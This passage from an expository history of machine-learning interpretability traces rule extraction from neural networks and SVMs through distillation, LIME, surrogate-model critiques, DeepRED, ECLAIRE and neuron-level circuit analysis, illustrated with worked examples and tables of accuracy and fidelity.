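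Scale was also a problem. Diederich (2008), a member of the group that developed the standard classification of methods, writes in an introduction to *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* that large rule sets extracted from networks explain little or nothing. He also cites Golea's 1996 finding that even Craven and Shavlik's 1994 sampling method had no polynomial limit on its running time in the worst case. But researchers knew from the beginning that the search took exponential time, and they published most of their methods anyway. Scale explains why many methods stayed limited to small problems, but not why the number of papers fell when it did.

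The number of papers on rule extraction fell before deep networks became common, so deep networks did not cause the decline. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that most extraction methods were designed for networks with no more than three hidden layers. This is a serious limitation today, but networks in the 1990s usually had one hidden layer. The number of papers rose again from 2016, when researchers wanted to explain deep networks.

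Small test data sets are another possible reason. Much of the evidence came from problems such as the 106 DNA sequences that Towell and Shavlik used, and a company with a large database could reasonably doubt that the results would carry over. Some data sets were larger, such as the 20,000 sequences in the TREPAN experiments. Craven and Shavlik recognised part of this problem in 1999, when they included the number of features and training cases in their concern about scalability. Diederich criticised benchmark data directly in 2008, but he was discussing extraction from a different kind of model.

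### Software and users

There is little evidence about the role of software beyond Craven and Shavlik's opinion. Other groups used TREPAN, including Baesens, Setiono and colleagues in their work on credit. Johansson and Niklasson used it in 2002 to predict the effects of car advertising, and found its trees more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, but still rather complicated. The available code probably encouraged other groups to use TREPAN, though it was also unusually easy to apply to an existing network. ANFIS has remained in standard engineering software despite its unreliable labels, which suggests that a method's availability may matter as much as its readability.

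The lack of users is better documented. In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997), Craven and Shavlik wrote that people who searched large databases for patterns seldom used neural networks, because the networks were hard to understand and slow to train. They thought the slow training was often manageable, since a network that adjusts its weights after every case can reach a reasonably good solution in one pass through a large data set. Rule extraction could help only with making networks easier to understand, and it added a step after training.

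Nine years later, the situation had apparently changed little. Huysmans, Baesens and Vanthienen (2006) reported in *Using rule extraction to improve the comprehensibility of predictive models* that neural networks and similar techniques were still largely confined to research despite superior benchmark results, and they blamed the lack of explanations. Researchers who developed explanation methods could be expected to favor this reason. Another possible reason is that networks offered little gain in accuracy in some applications. In credit scoring, for example, logistic regression often predicted about as well as a network.

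Few organizations depended on neural networks, whatever the reason, so few had a strong need for rule extraction. Most potential users could choose a readable model from the start instead of having to explain a network they already relied on. Although HNC's fraud detection network was widely used, the company had its own, much faster way of producing reasons.

It also wasn't clear what users should do with the extracted rules. Yao (2005), in *Knowledge extracted from trained neural networks*, called this an open research question, 17 years after the first extraction methods. The shortage of users is a good explanation for the low impact that Craven and Shavlik described, but not for the later fall in the number of papers, since there had been just as few users when the field was growing.

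### The move to support vector machines

A change in the preferred type of model explains the timing better. Support vector machines, or SVMs, became popular around the time that papers on extraction from networks grew scarcer. An SVM keeps some of its training cases, called support vectors, and classifies a new case x by the sign of

Σ_i α_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b

Here x_i is a support vector, y_i is its class (+1 or −1), α_i is its weight and b is a constant. The kernel function K measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is K(x_i, x) = exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / σ²), which is also used in radial basis function networks.

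Suppose an SVM has one input, with a positive support vector at 1 and a negative one at 3. Both weights and σ are 1, and b is 0. For a new case at 1.5, the sum is 0.78 − 0.11 = 0.67, so the SVM classifies it as positive. The rule "positive if x is below 2" describes this SVM exactly. With hundreds of support vectors and dozens of inputs, the sum is as hard to interpret as a neural network.

Martens and colleagues give two reasons for preferring SVMs. Training a network can end in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error even though a better solution exists. Training an SVM is a convex problem, so this cannot happen. A network's designer also has to choose the number of layers and units, while an SVM needs only a few settings. Both kinds of model were about equally accurate in benchmark studies.

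El Mekkaoui and colleagues, writing with hindsight, offer falling interest in neural networks only as a possible explanation. But Martens and colleagues were already calling SVMs the state of the art in 2008, and described extracting rules from them as the natural next step. This supports the explanation for the years after 2001, but not for the complaints of 1999, when researchers in the field were still busy with neural networks.

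The shift from neural networks to SVMs need not have hurt rule extraction, since SVMs are just as opaque. A pedagogical method can use an SVM as its oracle without modification, but most methods from the 1990s analysed a network's weights and hidden units, so they did not transfer directly. Martens and colleagues list only five methods designed for SVMs between 2002 and 2007, and note that researchers had rarely applied the existing pedagogical methods to SVMs.

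One of the five, SVM+Prototypes (2002), shows that the old difficulties returned. The program separates the training cases by the class the SVM predicts and finds the centre of each group. It then draws a box using the centre and the support vector farthest from it. If the box extends into the other class's region, the program splits the group into two clusters, then three, and draws smaller boxes. Each finished box becomes a conjunctive rule. Some cases fall into no box and others into boxes for both classes, and every rule has a condition on every input. One way to test a box is to classify all its corners, but with 20 inputs it has more than a million.

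ALBA, a later method by Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009), creates extra cases near the support vectors, where the boundary between the classes lies. The SVM labels these cases, and a rule learner derives rules from them.

Diederich objected that most of these studies used benchmark data with few features, although the main strength of SVMs was handling thousands. He tried a harder problem, classifying 914 business news articles from the Persian Gulf with word frequencies as features. The tree learner could not handle the full vocabulary, so Diederich gave it only 200 words. It produced seven rules, with 17 conditions in total, for recognising one author. One assigned an article to the author if "interest" was absent, "percent" was frequent and "product" was not. Such rules are short, but Diederich considered isolated words hard to interpret.

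Rules for recognising an emotion in the articles were less successful. The tree learner was trained on the SVM's output for 120 articles, eight of which expressed the emotion. In cross-validation, which tests a model on cases held out of training, the tree missed nearly all eight. Its output differed from the SVM's in 13.3% of cases, whereas a rule that always gave "no" would have differed in only 6.7%.

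### Extraction from trees and groups of models

Combinations of decision trees also competed with neural networks. Boosting trains a series of trees, each giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong, and combines their outputs by vote. A person can read each tree but not easily predict the result of the vote. Johansson and colleagues designed their program, G-REX, to extract rules from any of these models, much as Craven and Shavlik had recommended.

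G-REX uses genetic programming. It starts with a population of candidate rules, scores each one by its fidelity to the model minus a penalty for length, and produces new candidates by combining and altering the best ones. Increasing the penalty gives shorter rules. The user chooses the building blocks, so the same program can produce Boolean rules, fuzzy rules or trees.

Johansson and colleagues used it to predict, four weeks ahead, whether a car make would have a good week in surveys of public awareness. They had 100 weeks of data for training and 50 for testing. These are the average accuracies for four makes, according to whether people named the make first or named it at all:

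| Model | Named first | Named at all |
|---|---|---|
| Group of neural networks | 82% | 84% |
| G-REX rule from the networks | 85% | 84% |
| Boosted trees | 67% | 77% |
| G-REX rule from the boosted trees | 68% | 73% |
| Single decision tree | 62% | 70% |

The extracted rules were usually short. A fuzzy rule for Ford predicted a good week if television spending was "rather high" and the previous survey result "very high". Rules extracted from the networks were much better than those from a tree learned from the data, so in this case the method helped someone who wanted a readable forecast.

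It is less clear that the rules explained the networks. Johansson and colleagues gave no fidelity figures, and argued that the rules were faithful because they performed about as well as the networks. For Hyundai, however, the rule correctly predicted who would be named first in 94% of test weeks, while the networks did so in 74%. The two must have disagreed in at least ten of the 50 weeks, so fidelity was at most 80%.

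*A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* later used a specially designed network, DIMLP, to compare rules extracted from groups of networks, boosted trees and SVMs on 25 classification problems. Two of the boosting methods produced the most complicated rule sets. A third, which used trees with a single test each, gave the simplest rules and the highest fidelity on almost every problem.

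## From extracted trees to distillation and surrogate explanations, 1997 to 2026

TREPAN used a network to label many cases and then grew a tree from them. The same technique can train other kinds of simpler model to imitate other kinds of complex model. From 1997, researchers used it to merge groups of models into one, to make networks smaller and to explain single decisions. They often call the complex model the teacher. The simpler model is a student if it replaces the teacher, and a surrogate if it helps people understand the teacher.

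### One readable model from many

Breiman and Shang had the same idea as Craven and Shavlik, and described "born again trees" in 1996, the same year as TREPAN. According to Bastani and colleagues, their method used rejection sampling, generating cases at random and discarding those that didn't reach the part of the tree being built. If every test splits the cases evenly, only about one case in a thousand passes ten tests in a row, so the deeper branches run short of data. TREPAN avoided most of this waste by choosing values that already satisfied the tests.

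In 1997, Domingos presented CMM, a program that applied the technique to ensembles, groups of models that decide jointly. An ensemble of rule sets is often more accurate and more stable than a single rule set, but it is hard to read, even if each member is short. CMM was meant to keep most of the gain in accuracy while producing one comprehensible model. It generates new cases, has the ensemble classify them, and gives the results to the same kind of learner that produced the members. The original data may have been too sparse to show the exact boundaries between classes, and the newly classified cases fill in the gaps.

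CMM and TREPAN worked in much the same way but had different aims. With CMM, Domingos used the ensemble only to get "accurate, stable and comprehensible" knowledge about the data. In Zhou's terms, this was extraction using a model.

### Making the model smaller

Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, dropped the goal of readability. The best models of the time were often ensembles with hundreds or thousands of members, which needed too much storage for a handheld computer and too much computation for a hearing aid. Buciluă and colleagues labelled synthetic cases with such an ensemble and trained a small neural network on them, usually without much loss of accuracy. Their method used a neural network as the simpler substitute for another model, whereas rule extraction in the 1990s had sought simpler substitutes for neural networks.

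Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed this approach in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and called it distillation. Their main change was to train the student on soft targets, the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the classes, including the wrong ones. TREPAN used only the class that its network predicted.

A network first computes a score z_i, called a logit, for each class. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

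q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The number T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher looks at a handwritten 2 and produces logits of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7", and ignore the other digits:

| | "2" | "3" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 99.74% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Teacher at T = 5 | 68.2% | 20.5% | 11.3% |

This 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. The label doesn't show this, and at T = 1 the difference between the soft targets for 3 and 7 is too small to affect training much. At T = 5, the student has to reproduce that difference. Another 2 might look more like a 7, so it would have different soft targets but the same label. The student trains at the high temperature and uses T = 1 afterwards.

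The effect of a very high temperature follows from the derivative of the cost. If the teacher has logits v_i and probabilities p_i, and the student has logits z_i and probabilities q_i, then

∂C/∂z_i = (q_i − p_i) / T

For large T, exp(z_i/T) is close to 1 + z_i/T. If each model's logits average zero over the N classes, the derivative is therefore close to (z_i − v_i) / (N T²), so training moves each of the student's logits towards the teacher's. Caruana's group had matched logits directly, which makes their method a special case of distillation. At lower temperatures, classes to which the teacher assigns very low probability have less influence on training. Hinton and colleagues found that lower temperatures helped very small students, which cannot reproduce everything in the teacher.

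They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at T = 20.

In another test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they raised its bias towards answering "3". They used the test images to choose the size of this correction, so the figure is somewhat inflated. But the student could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits, since class names alone would have taught it almost nothing about 3s.

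Distillation also worked for speech recognition. A single network classified 58.9% of short segments of sound correctly, ten networks together classified 61.1%, and one network distilled from the ten classified 60.8%.

These results measure accuracy, not fidelity. On the digits, teacher and student may have disagreed on as few as 7 images or as many as 141. Hinton and colleagues also recommended training the student partly on the correct answers, because a student that can't match its teacher exactly does better if it errs towards the correct answer. This makes sense if the student is meant to replace the teacher, but it would hide some of the teacher's mistakes from anyone who used the student to look for them.

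### Trees learned from deep networks

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, returned to student models that people can read. They thought it wise to give up trying to understand a deep network through its hidden units, and instead trained a decision tree to reproduce the network's outputs.

Each test in a soft decision tree is a weighted sum of all the inputs, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. If the first test sends an image right with probability 0.9 and the next sends it left with probability 0.8, that path has a probability of 0.72. The tree outputs the class probabilities stored at the end of the most probable path. Because the branch probabilities change smoothly, gradient training can adjust all the tests together, whereas TREPAN had to choose them one at a time.

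| Problem | Tree learned from data | Tree learned with the teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Letters described by numerical features | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The teacher made the trees more accurate, as it had in Craven and Shavlik's experiments, but they remained much less accurate than it. By the earlier limit on fidelity and accuracy, the letter tree agreed with its teacher on at most 85.1% of cases. This doesn't count against Frosst and Hinton's method, because they intended the tree to replace the network, but the tree would be a poor guide to the network.

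It is also harder to read than one would expect of a tree. With eight levels of tests, explaining the classification of one digit takes eight sets of weights, each with a weight for every pixel. People can view these weights as pictures. Near the bottom of one tree, a test that separated 3s from 8s responded to the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. The letter data have no such pictures, so a reader would face the same kind of weighted sums that made NeuroLinear's rules hard to follow.

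Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, kept the original model in use and extracted an ordinary tree to find the model's faults. Like TREPAN, their program generates new cases for each node and has the model label them. To improve on TREPAN, which draws each feature separately, it first divides the training data into overlapping clusters, then picks a cluster and draws the features from it. If one cluster contains young people with low cholesterol and another old people with high cholesterol, few artificial cases will mix the two. The program still draws features independently within a cluster, so some impossible cases remain.

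Bastani and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, as the number of generated cases grows, the extracted tree approaches the one their step-by-step procedure would find with unlimited data. That tree may still disagree with the model, so the theorem guarantees stability but not fidelity. On three medical classification problems with neural networks, the generated cases raised fidelity by 0.007 to 0.033, measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

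In a more direct test, the researchers trained models to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months and deliberately left in an input that gives away the answer, the time until the cancer returned. This input appeared in all ten extracted trees and was the first split in six.

Smaller faults were harder to see in the trees. When models predicted students' grades, gender appeared in seven of ten trees. The other three models also used gender, although it did not appear in their trees. Changing a student's gender in those models moved the predicted grade by 0.11 to 0.32 points out of 20.

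### Explaining one prediction with LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, doubted that a readable model could imitate a complex one everywhere, and asked for an imitation that was accurate only near the case in question. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of one case, runs them through the model, and fits a short weighted sum to the results. The explanation of case x is

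ξ(x) = argmin_g [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ_z π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z'))²

Here f is the original model and g a candidate explanation. Each altered copy z has a simplified form z' that records which parts of the original case, such as words in a text or patches of an image, are still present. The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) falls as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. Ω penalises complexity, and in their experiments it excludes explanations with more than a chosen number of parts.

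The lending network described earlier, which takes 40 points off an applicant's score for a recent move, a recent job change or both, shows what this does. Take an applicant with both, and let σ be such that each change to the case halves its weight. With only two factors, one can use all four combinations instead of a random sample:

| Recent move | New job | Weight | Points lost | Points lost according to the explanation |
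|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 40 | 44.4 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 40 | 31.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 40 | 31.1 |
| No | No | 0.25 | 0 | 17.8 |

The best-fitting sum is 17.8 + 13.3 × (move) + 13.3 × (new job). LIME therefore identifies both factors and ranks them equally, whereas a program that changed one factor at a time would have found neither. But the sum wrongly implies that an applicant who had kept the old job would have lost 13.3 fewer points.

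The size of the effect also depends on σ. If all four combinations count equally, each factor gets 20 points. If each change cuts the weight to a tenth, each factor gets 3.6. All three explanations correctly solve the same formula for the same applicant and network, and nothing in the network determines which one to report.

Random sampling adds further variation when there are too many combinations to try them all. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified sources of uncertainty in how LIME fits its explanations and warned users not to overlook them. FICO's comparison of LIME with its own reason codes showed that the choice of method also matters.

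Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on readable models that used at most ten features for any one case, so the correct features were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple models, but deep networks have no known list of features to check against, and recovering the right features doesn't guarantee the right weights.

LIME was most convincing as a way to find faults that test scores had missed. One model that sorted newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity" was 94% accurate on posts held out of training. LIME's explanations of its predictions included words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The model was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same two subjects. A version trained without many of these words scored 69.0% on the web pages, despite scoring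 only 88.6% on the original test. People without training in machine learning could usually pick the better model from the explanations.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. However, the models' faults in these experiments were large, and people could recognise them with everyday knowledge. The participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment had no such knowledge, and explanations with larger errors hardly helped them.

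### Who knew about the earlier work

The methods differ from TREPAN mainly in what they ask the complex model for, where the inputs come from and who uses the result:

| Method | What the complex model supplies | Simpler model | Inputs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN (1996) | Classes | Tree with m-of-n tests | Training cases and artificial cases for each node | Understanding a network |
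| CMM (1997) | Classes | Rules or a tree | Artificial cases | A readable account of the data |
| Model compression (2006) | Numerical scores | Small network | Synthetic cases | Saving storage and time |
| Distillation (2015) | Soft targets | Smaller network | Training or unlabelled cases | Cheaper use by many people |
| LIME (2016) | Probability of one class | Short weighted sum | Altered copies of one case | Explaining one decision |
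| Soft decision tree (2017) | Soft targets | Tree with weighted sums | Training cases | A replacement that people can explain |
| Model extraction (2017) | Classes or numbers | Tree with single-input tests | Artificial cases for each node | Finding a model's faults |

Their reference lists show that some of these researchers knew the earlier work. Buciluă and colleagues cite both the TREPAN paper and Domingos's 1997 paper. Hinton and colleagues credit Caruana's group with pioneering the strategy, but none of their nine references is to work on rule extraction, so the only documented link from TREPAN to distillation is through the 2006 paper. Ribeiro and colleagues cite TREPAN as an example of the global imitation they wanted to avoid. Each group might still have arrived at its method without the earlier work.

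The other two methods only resemble the earlier work. Frosst and Hinton had nearly the same goal as Craven and Shavlik, but they cited distillation, model compression and LIME, and did not cite any work on rule extraction. Bastani and colleagues wrote that earlier extraction methods had focused on specific families of models, and cited three methods for ensembles of trees. A later version of their paper also cites Breiman and Shang but still omits TREPAN, a 1996 method that needs only a model's outputs.

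Differences in vocabulary probably contributed to this. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists model compression, compact approximations, mimicking models and teacher-student models as names for closely related ideas, and a researcher searching for any of these would have been unlikely to find "rule extraction".

### Whether to imitate a model at all

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people should use a readable model from the start when the stakes are high. A surrogate that always matched the original model would make the original unnecessary. If the surrogate matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original in a tenth of cases, and Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the original model.

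This is a little too strong. Anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a particular case, and disregard the explanation if they don't. Perfect fidelity is also possible for some models. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) studies how to construct the smallest single tree that reproduces an ensemble of trees, although even that tree may be too large to read.

Rudin's other objection is harder to answer, because it applies even when the surrogate's predictions match the original model's. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can rely on race even if the original model uses only age and criminal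 history. The earlier example of home ownership and mortgages shows the same problem. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

The advice to start with a readable model depends on how much less accurate such a model is, and Rudin considers the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a 2018 competition, FICO asked entrants to build a black box for credit risk and then explain it, but readable models predicted just as well.

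Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models for other problems. A limited data set usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one. The argument doesn't provide a way to find such a model or guarantee that one exists for a given problem.

The case for imitation is stronger for images and text. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of five to ten features is unsuitable for text, and Frosst and Hinton's best tree for classifying digits made four times as many errors as the network. For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. The comparisons are readable, but an ordinary deep network still computes the features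 they use.

Outsiders checking someone else's model also cannot start with a readable one. ProPublica could not replace COMPAS, whose makers kept the formula secret. Rudin suggests that governments could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least require companies to report how well readable models perform. Until governments do so, outsiders have to rely on surrogates or on direct tests, such as changing one input and running the model again.

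### Language models and the return to hidden units

Distillation has become a common way to make smaller language models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released six models trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger model R1. These students learned from written answers rather than soft targets, so the teacher served as an oracle, much as the original network does in TREPAN. The smallest student had 1.5 billion parameters, so it needed less computing power than R1 but was no easier to interpret.

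Surrogates are harder to apply to models that generate text. LIME needs a number to fit, such as the probability that a review is positive. An answer of several paragraphs has no such number, so the user must first decide what to measure. Deleting words from a question can also produce text unlike anything people write, and the model's response may reveal little about its normal behaviour. TREPAN had the same problem when it generated examples of telephone faults that could not occur.

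The other methods in this section learn from a model's answers alone. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that also uses the network's internals. It can turn a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, which is faster than the best known methods for learning a tree from data or queries. The algorithm assumes that the hidden units encode, in a simple linear form, whether an input follows each path of the tree, so the guarantee doesn't cover networks that reach the same answers in some other way.

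## Reading the inside of deep networks, 2016 to 2026

Most decompositional methods of the 1990s could handle only one hidden layer. When networks with many layers became common, some researchers extended the old methods to them. Others studied single hidden units or small groups of units, without trying to turn the whole network into rules.

### DeepRED and the growth of merged rules

In *DeepRED* (2016), Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen presented what they believed was the first extraction algorithm tested on deep networks. The algorithm extends Sato and Tsukimoto's CRED, which describes hidden units with decision trees instead of searching their weights.

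The program runs the training cases through the network and records every activation. C4.5 then learns a tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. Suppose this tree gives the rule

if h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, then class 1

The program next learns a second tree to predict, from the layer below, whether h2 > 0.5. It does the same for h1 ≤ 0.6 and continues down to the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules into one another, layer by layer, and deletes redundant conditions and self-contradictory rules.

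C4.5 chooses the cut-off points, and one unit can have several, so DeepRED doesn't need units that behave like switches. But substitution multiplies the number of rules. If three rules lead to h2 > 0.5 and four lead to h1 ≤ 0.6, the single rule above becomes 12 rules, and every further layer can multiply that number again.

The test networks were small. One had 784 inputs and hidden layers of 10 and 5 units, and distinguished handwritten 1s from other digits with 98.8% accuracy. Another, which Zilke and colleagues built by hand, computed the parity of eight inputs with five hidden layers. An ordinary tree learner trained on 150 of the 256 possible cases cannot predict the rest, but each unit in the network can compute a small part of the function, which a tree can learn from few cases. Zilke and colleagues report that DeepRED succeeded on this network and beat a pedagogical method on several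 tasks. However, a correct rule set for parity needs 128 conjunctive rules, too many to be of much use to a reader.

In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz made extraction easier by retraining the network first. Craven's objection to specially prepared networks also applies to this method.

### ECLAIRE

DeepRED's running time grows exponentially with the depth of the network and the number of training cases. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this with a method called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. For each rule, it then finds the training cases that meet all the rule's conditions, such as "h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6", and learns a tree that predicts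 directly from the inputs whether a case meets them. This avoids learning separate rules for h1 and h2, whose number would multiply when they were combined. The final rules from all the layers decide the answer by majority vote.

The researchers compared ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED that used C5.0, the successor to C4.5. They also ran C5.0 by itself on the training cases, labelled with the network's answers, which is a simple pedagogical method:

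| Problem | Hidden layers | DeepRED version: fidelity (rules) | ECLAIRE: fidelity (rules) | C5.0 alone: fidelity (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two inputs is high | 64, 32, 16 | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) | 53.0% (1) |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 128, 16 | 92.3% (4,141) | 94.7% (48) | 93.0% (22) |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 128, 16 | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (30) | 89.3% (13) |
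| Particle detection, MAGIC | 64, 32, 16 | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) | 85.4% (58) |
| Particle detection, MiniBooNE | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) | 94.1% (151) |
| Recognising 26 letters | 128, 64 | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) | 60.3% (468) |

ECLAIRE was clearly better than DeepRED, whose rules for the letters matched the network about as often as guessing would. Compared with C5.0 alone, ECLAIRE gained at most two percentage points of fidelity on the four medical and physics problems and needed between two and ten times as many rules, and it did worse on the letters. Looking inside the network made a large difference only on the first problem, an artificial one with eight irrelevant inputs that the researchers chose because it is hard for tree learners.

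On the tissue problem, 91.3% of the samples belong to one class, so always predicting that class would have been more accurate than ECLAIRE's rules, which were right in 88.9% of cases. However, it would never have identified the rarer tumours.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call ECLAIRE decompositional, but because it produces no rules for individual units, it is closer to an eclectic method in the 1995 classification.

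### Phrases from a recurrent network

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, extracted rules from networks that read text. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that carries a list of numbers, called the cell state, from word to word. Adjustable gates control how much of the cell state the network keeps and how much it passes on.

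Let c_j be the cell state after word j, o_T the output gate after the last word, and W_i the weights for class i. Each word then gets a factor

β_ij = exp(W_i (o_T ⊙ (tanh c_j − tanh c_(j−1))))

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. When one multiplies the factors for all the words, the intermediate terms cancel and leave exactly the network's score for the class before normalisation. A factor above 1 means that the word raised the score. A refined version also allows for what the gates later discarded.

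The program looks for phrases of one to five words that consistently favour one class across many texts, and ranks them. To classify a new text, it goes down the list and assigns the class of the first phrase that appears in the text. For Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the top phrases included "hidden gem" and "never go back there".

On Yelp reviews, the LSTM was 95.3% accurate and the phrases were 86.5% accurate. On single sentences from film reviews, their accuracies were 87.3% and 76.2%. Murdoch and Szlam did not measure fidelity, but with two classes, these accuracies imply that it was between 82% and 91% for Yelp and between 64% and 89% for the film sentences.

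The phrases failed where context mattered. One critic wrote "gets the job done", which sounds like praise, about a film that was only good enough for "a sleepy afternoon rental". The LSTM correctly classified that sentence as negative, but the phrase rule did not. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, a 2018 survey, counts both DeepRED and these phrases as decompositional. Yet the phrases don't mention hidden units, so a reader learns which words matter but not what any part of the network does.

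### Which layers m-of-n rules can describe

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) tested the 1990s approach more directly in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. The researchers searched for an m-of-n rule for one hidden unit at a time.

The program first chooses a cut-off that turns the unit into a yes-or-no condition, and does the same for its inputs. It then ranks the inputs by the size of their weights and tries only rules that use the top one, the top two, and so on. For a unit that sees a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, this leaves 325 rules to check, not counting trivial ones, instead of about 419 million. The program picks the rule with the lowest value of

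L = E + βC

E is the share of cases in which the rule and the unit disagree, and β sets the penalty for complexity. C depends on the number of conditions in the rule when someone writes it out as conjunctive rules. For one unit in a network that classified pictures of clothing, the result changed with the penalty:

| Penalty | Rule | Conditions when written out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 2.5% |
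| Mild | 3 of 4 | 12 | 4.3% |
| Heavy | 1 of 1 | 1 | 13% |

(The paper prints these errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but its other results indicate that they are fractions.)

The last layer was the easiest to describe. In three networks trained on digits, clothing and faces, simple rules for the output units were right in 98.7% to 99.9% of cases. These figures are a little less impressive than they sound, because if an output unit is on for one digit in ten, a rule that it is never on is already right 90% of the time. The rules also refer to hidden units in the layer below, which still need to be explained.

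Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule for those hidden units that was both simple and accurate, and sometimes no accurate rule of any length. They suspected that many inputs each had too little effect to be included in a rule but had a large effect together. Units that level off at both ends of their range, and so behave more like switches, allowed simpler rules than ReLUs.

The study also gave every rule the true activations from the layer below, so errors could not accumulate as they would in a complete description. If each rule is wrong 6% of the time and a unit depends on ten such rules, all ten are right only 54% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. Odense and d'Avila Garcez concluded that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic, though it is useful for some parts of the network.

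### Finding a circuit and testing it

Researchers in what is now called mechanistic interpretability usually start from one behaviour of a network. They look for features, the things the network represents internally, and for circuits, the small sets of components that produce the behaviour. Much of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer alternates between attention blocks, which move information between words, and blocks with a layer of hidden units, which these researchers call neurons. The network multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total, which later layers take as input.

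Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers measured the margin m, the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

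To find the neurons responsible, they compared each neuron's activation v in the two versions of a sentence and calculated

Δv × ∂m/∂v

Each neuron's score is the change in its activation multiplied by the rate at which the margin responds to that change. They calculated the scores on a simplified version of the model and kept the highest-scoring neurons.

To test this hypothesis about which neurons matter, the researchers intervened in the original model. They fixed every neuron outside the proposed circuit at its average activation and measured whether the margin remained. They also did the opposite, fixing the neurons in the circuit and leaving the rest alone.

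Suppose the margin is 4.0 in the intact model and 0.5 with all neurons fixed. If the circuit alone gives 3.65, it has restored 3.15 of the missing 3.5, so its "faithfulness" is 0.9. If the margin is 0.85 without the circuit, the other neurons supply only a tenth of the effect. A perfect circuit would score 1 on the first test and 0 on the second. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both scores on sentences the researchers had not used to find it.

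The main extraction methods of the 1990s had no such test. Some removed connections and checked that the network still worked, but did so to shrink the network before describing it. Unlike a set of rules judged only by fidelity, a circuit predicts what happens when someone removes a hidden unit, so an experiment can refute it.

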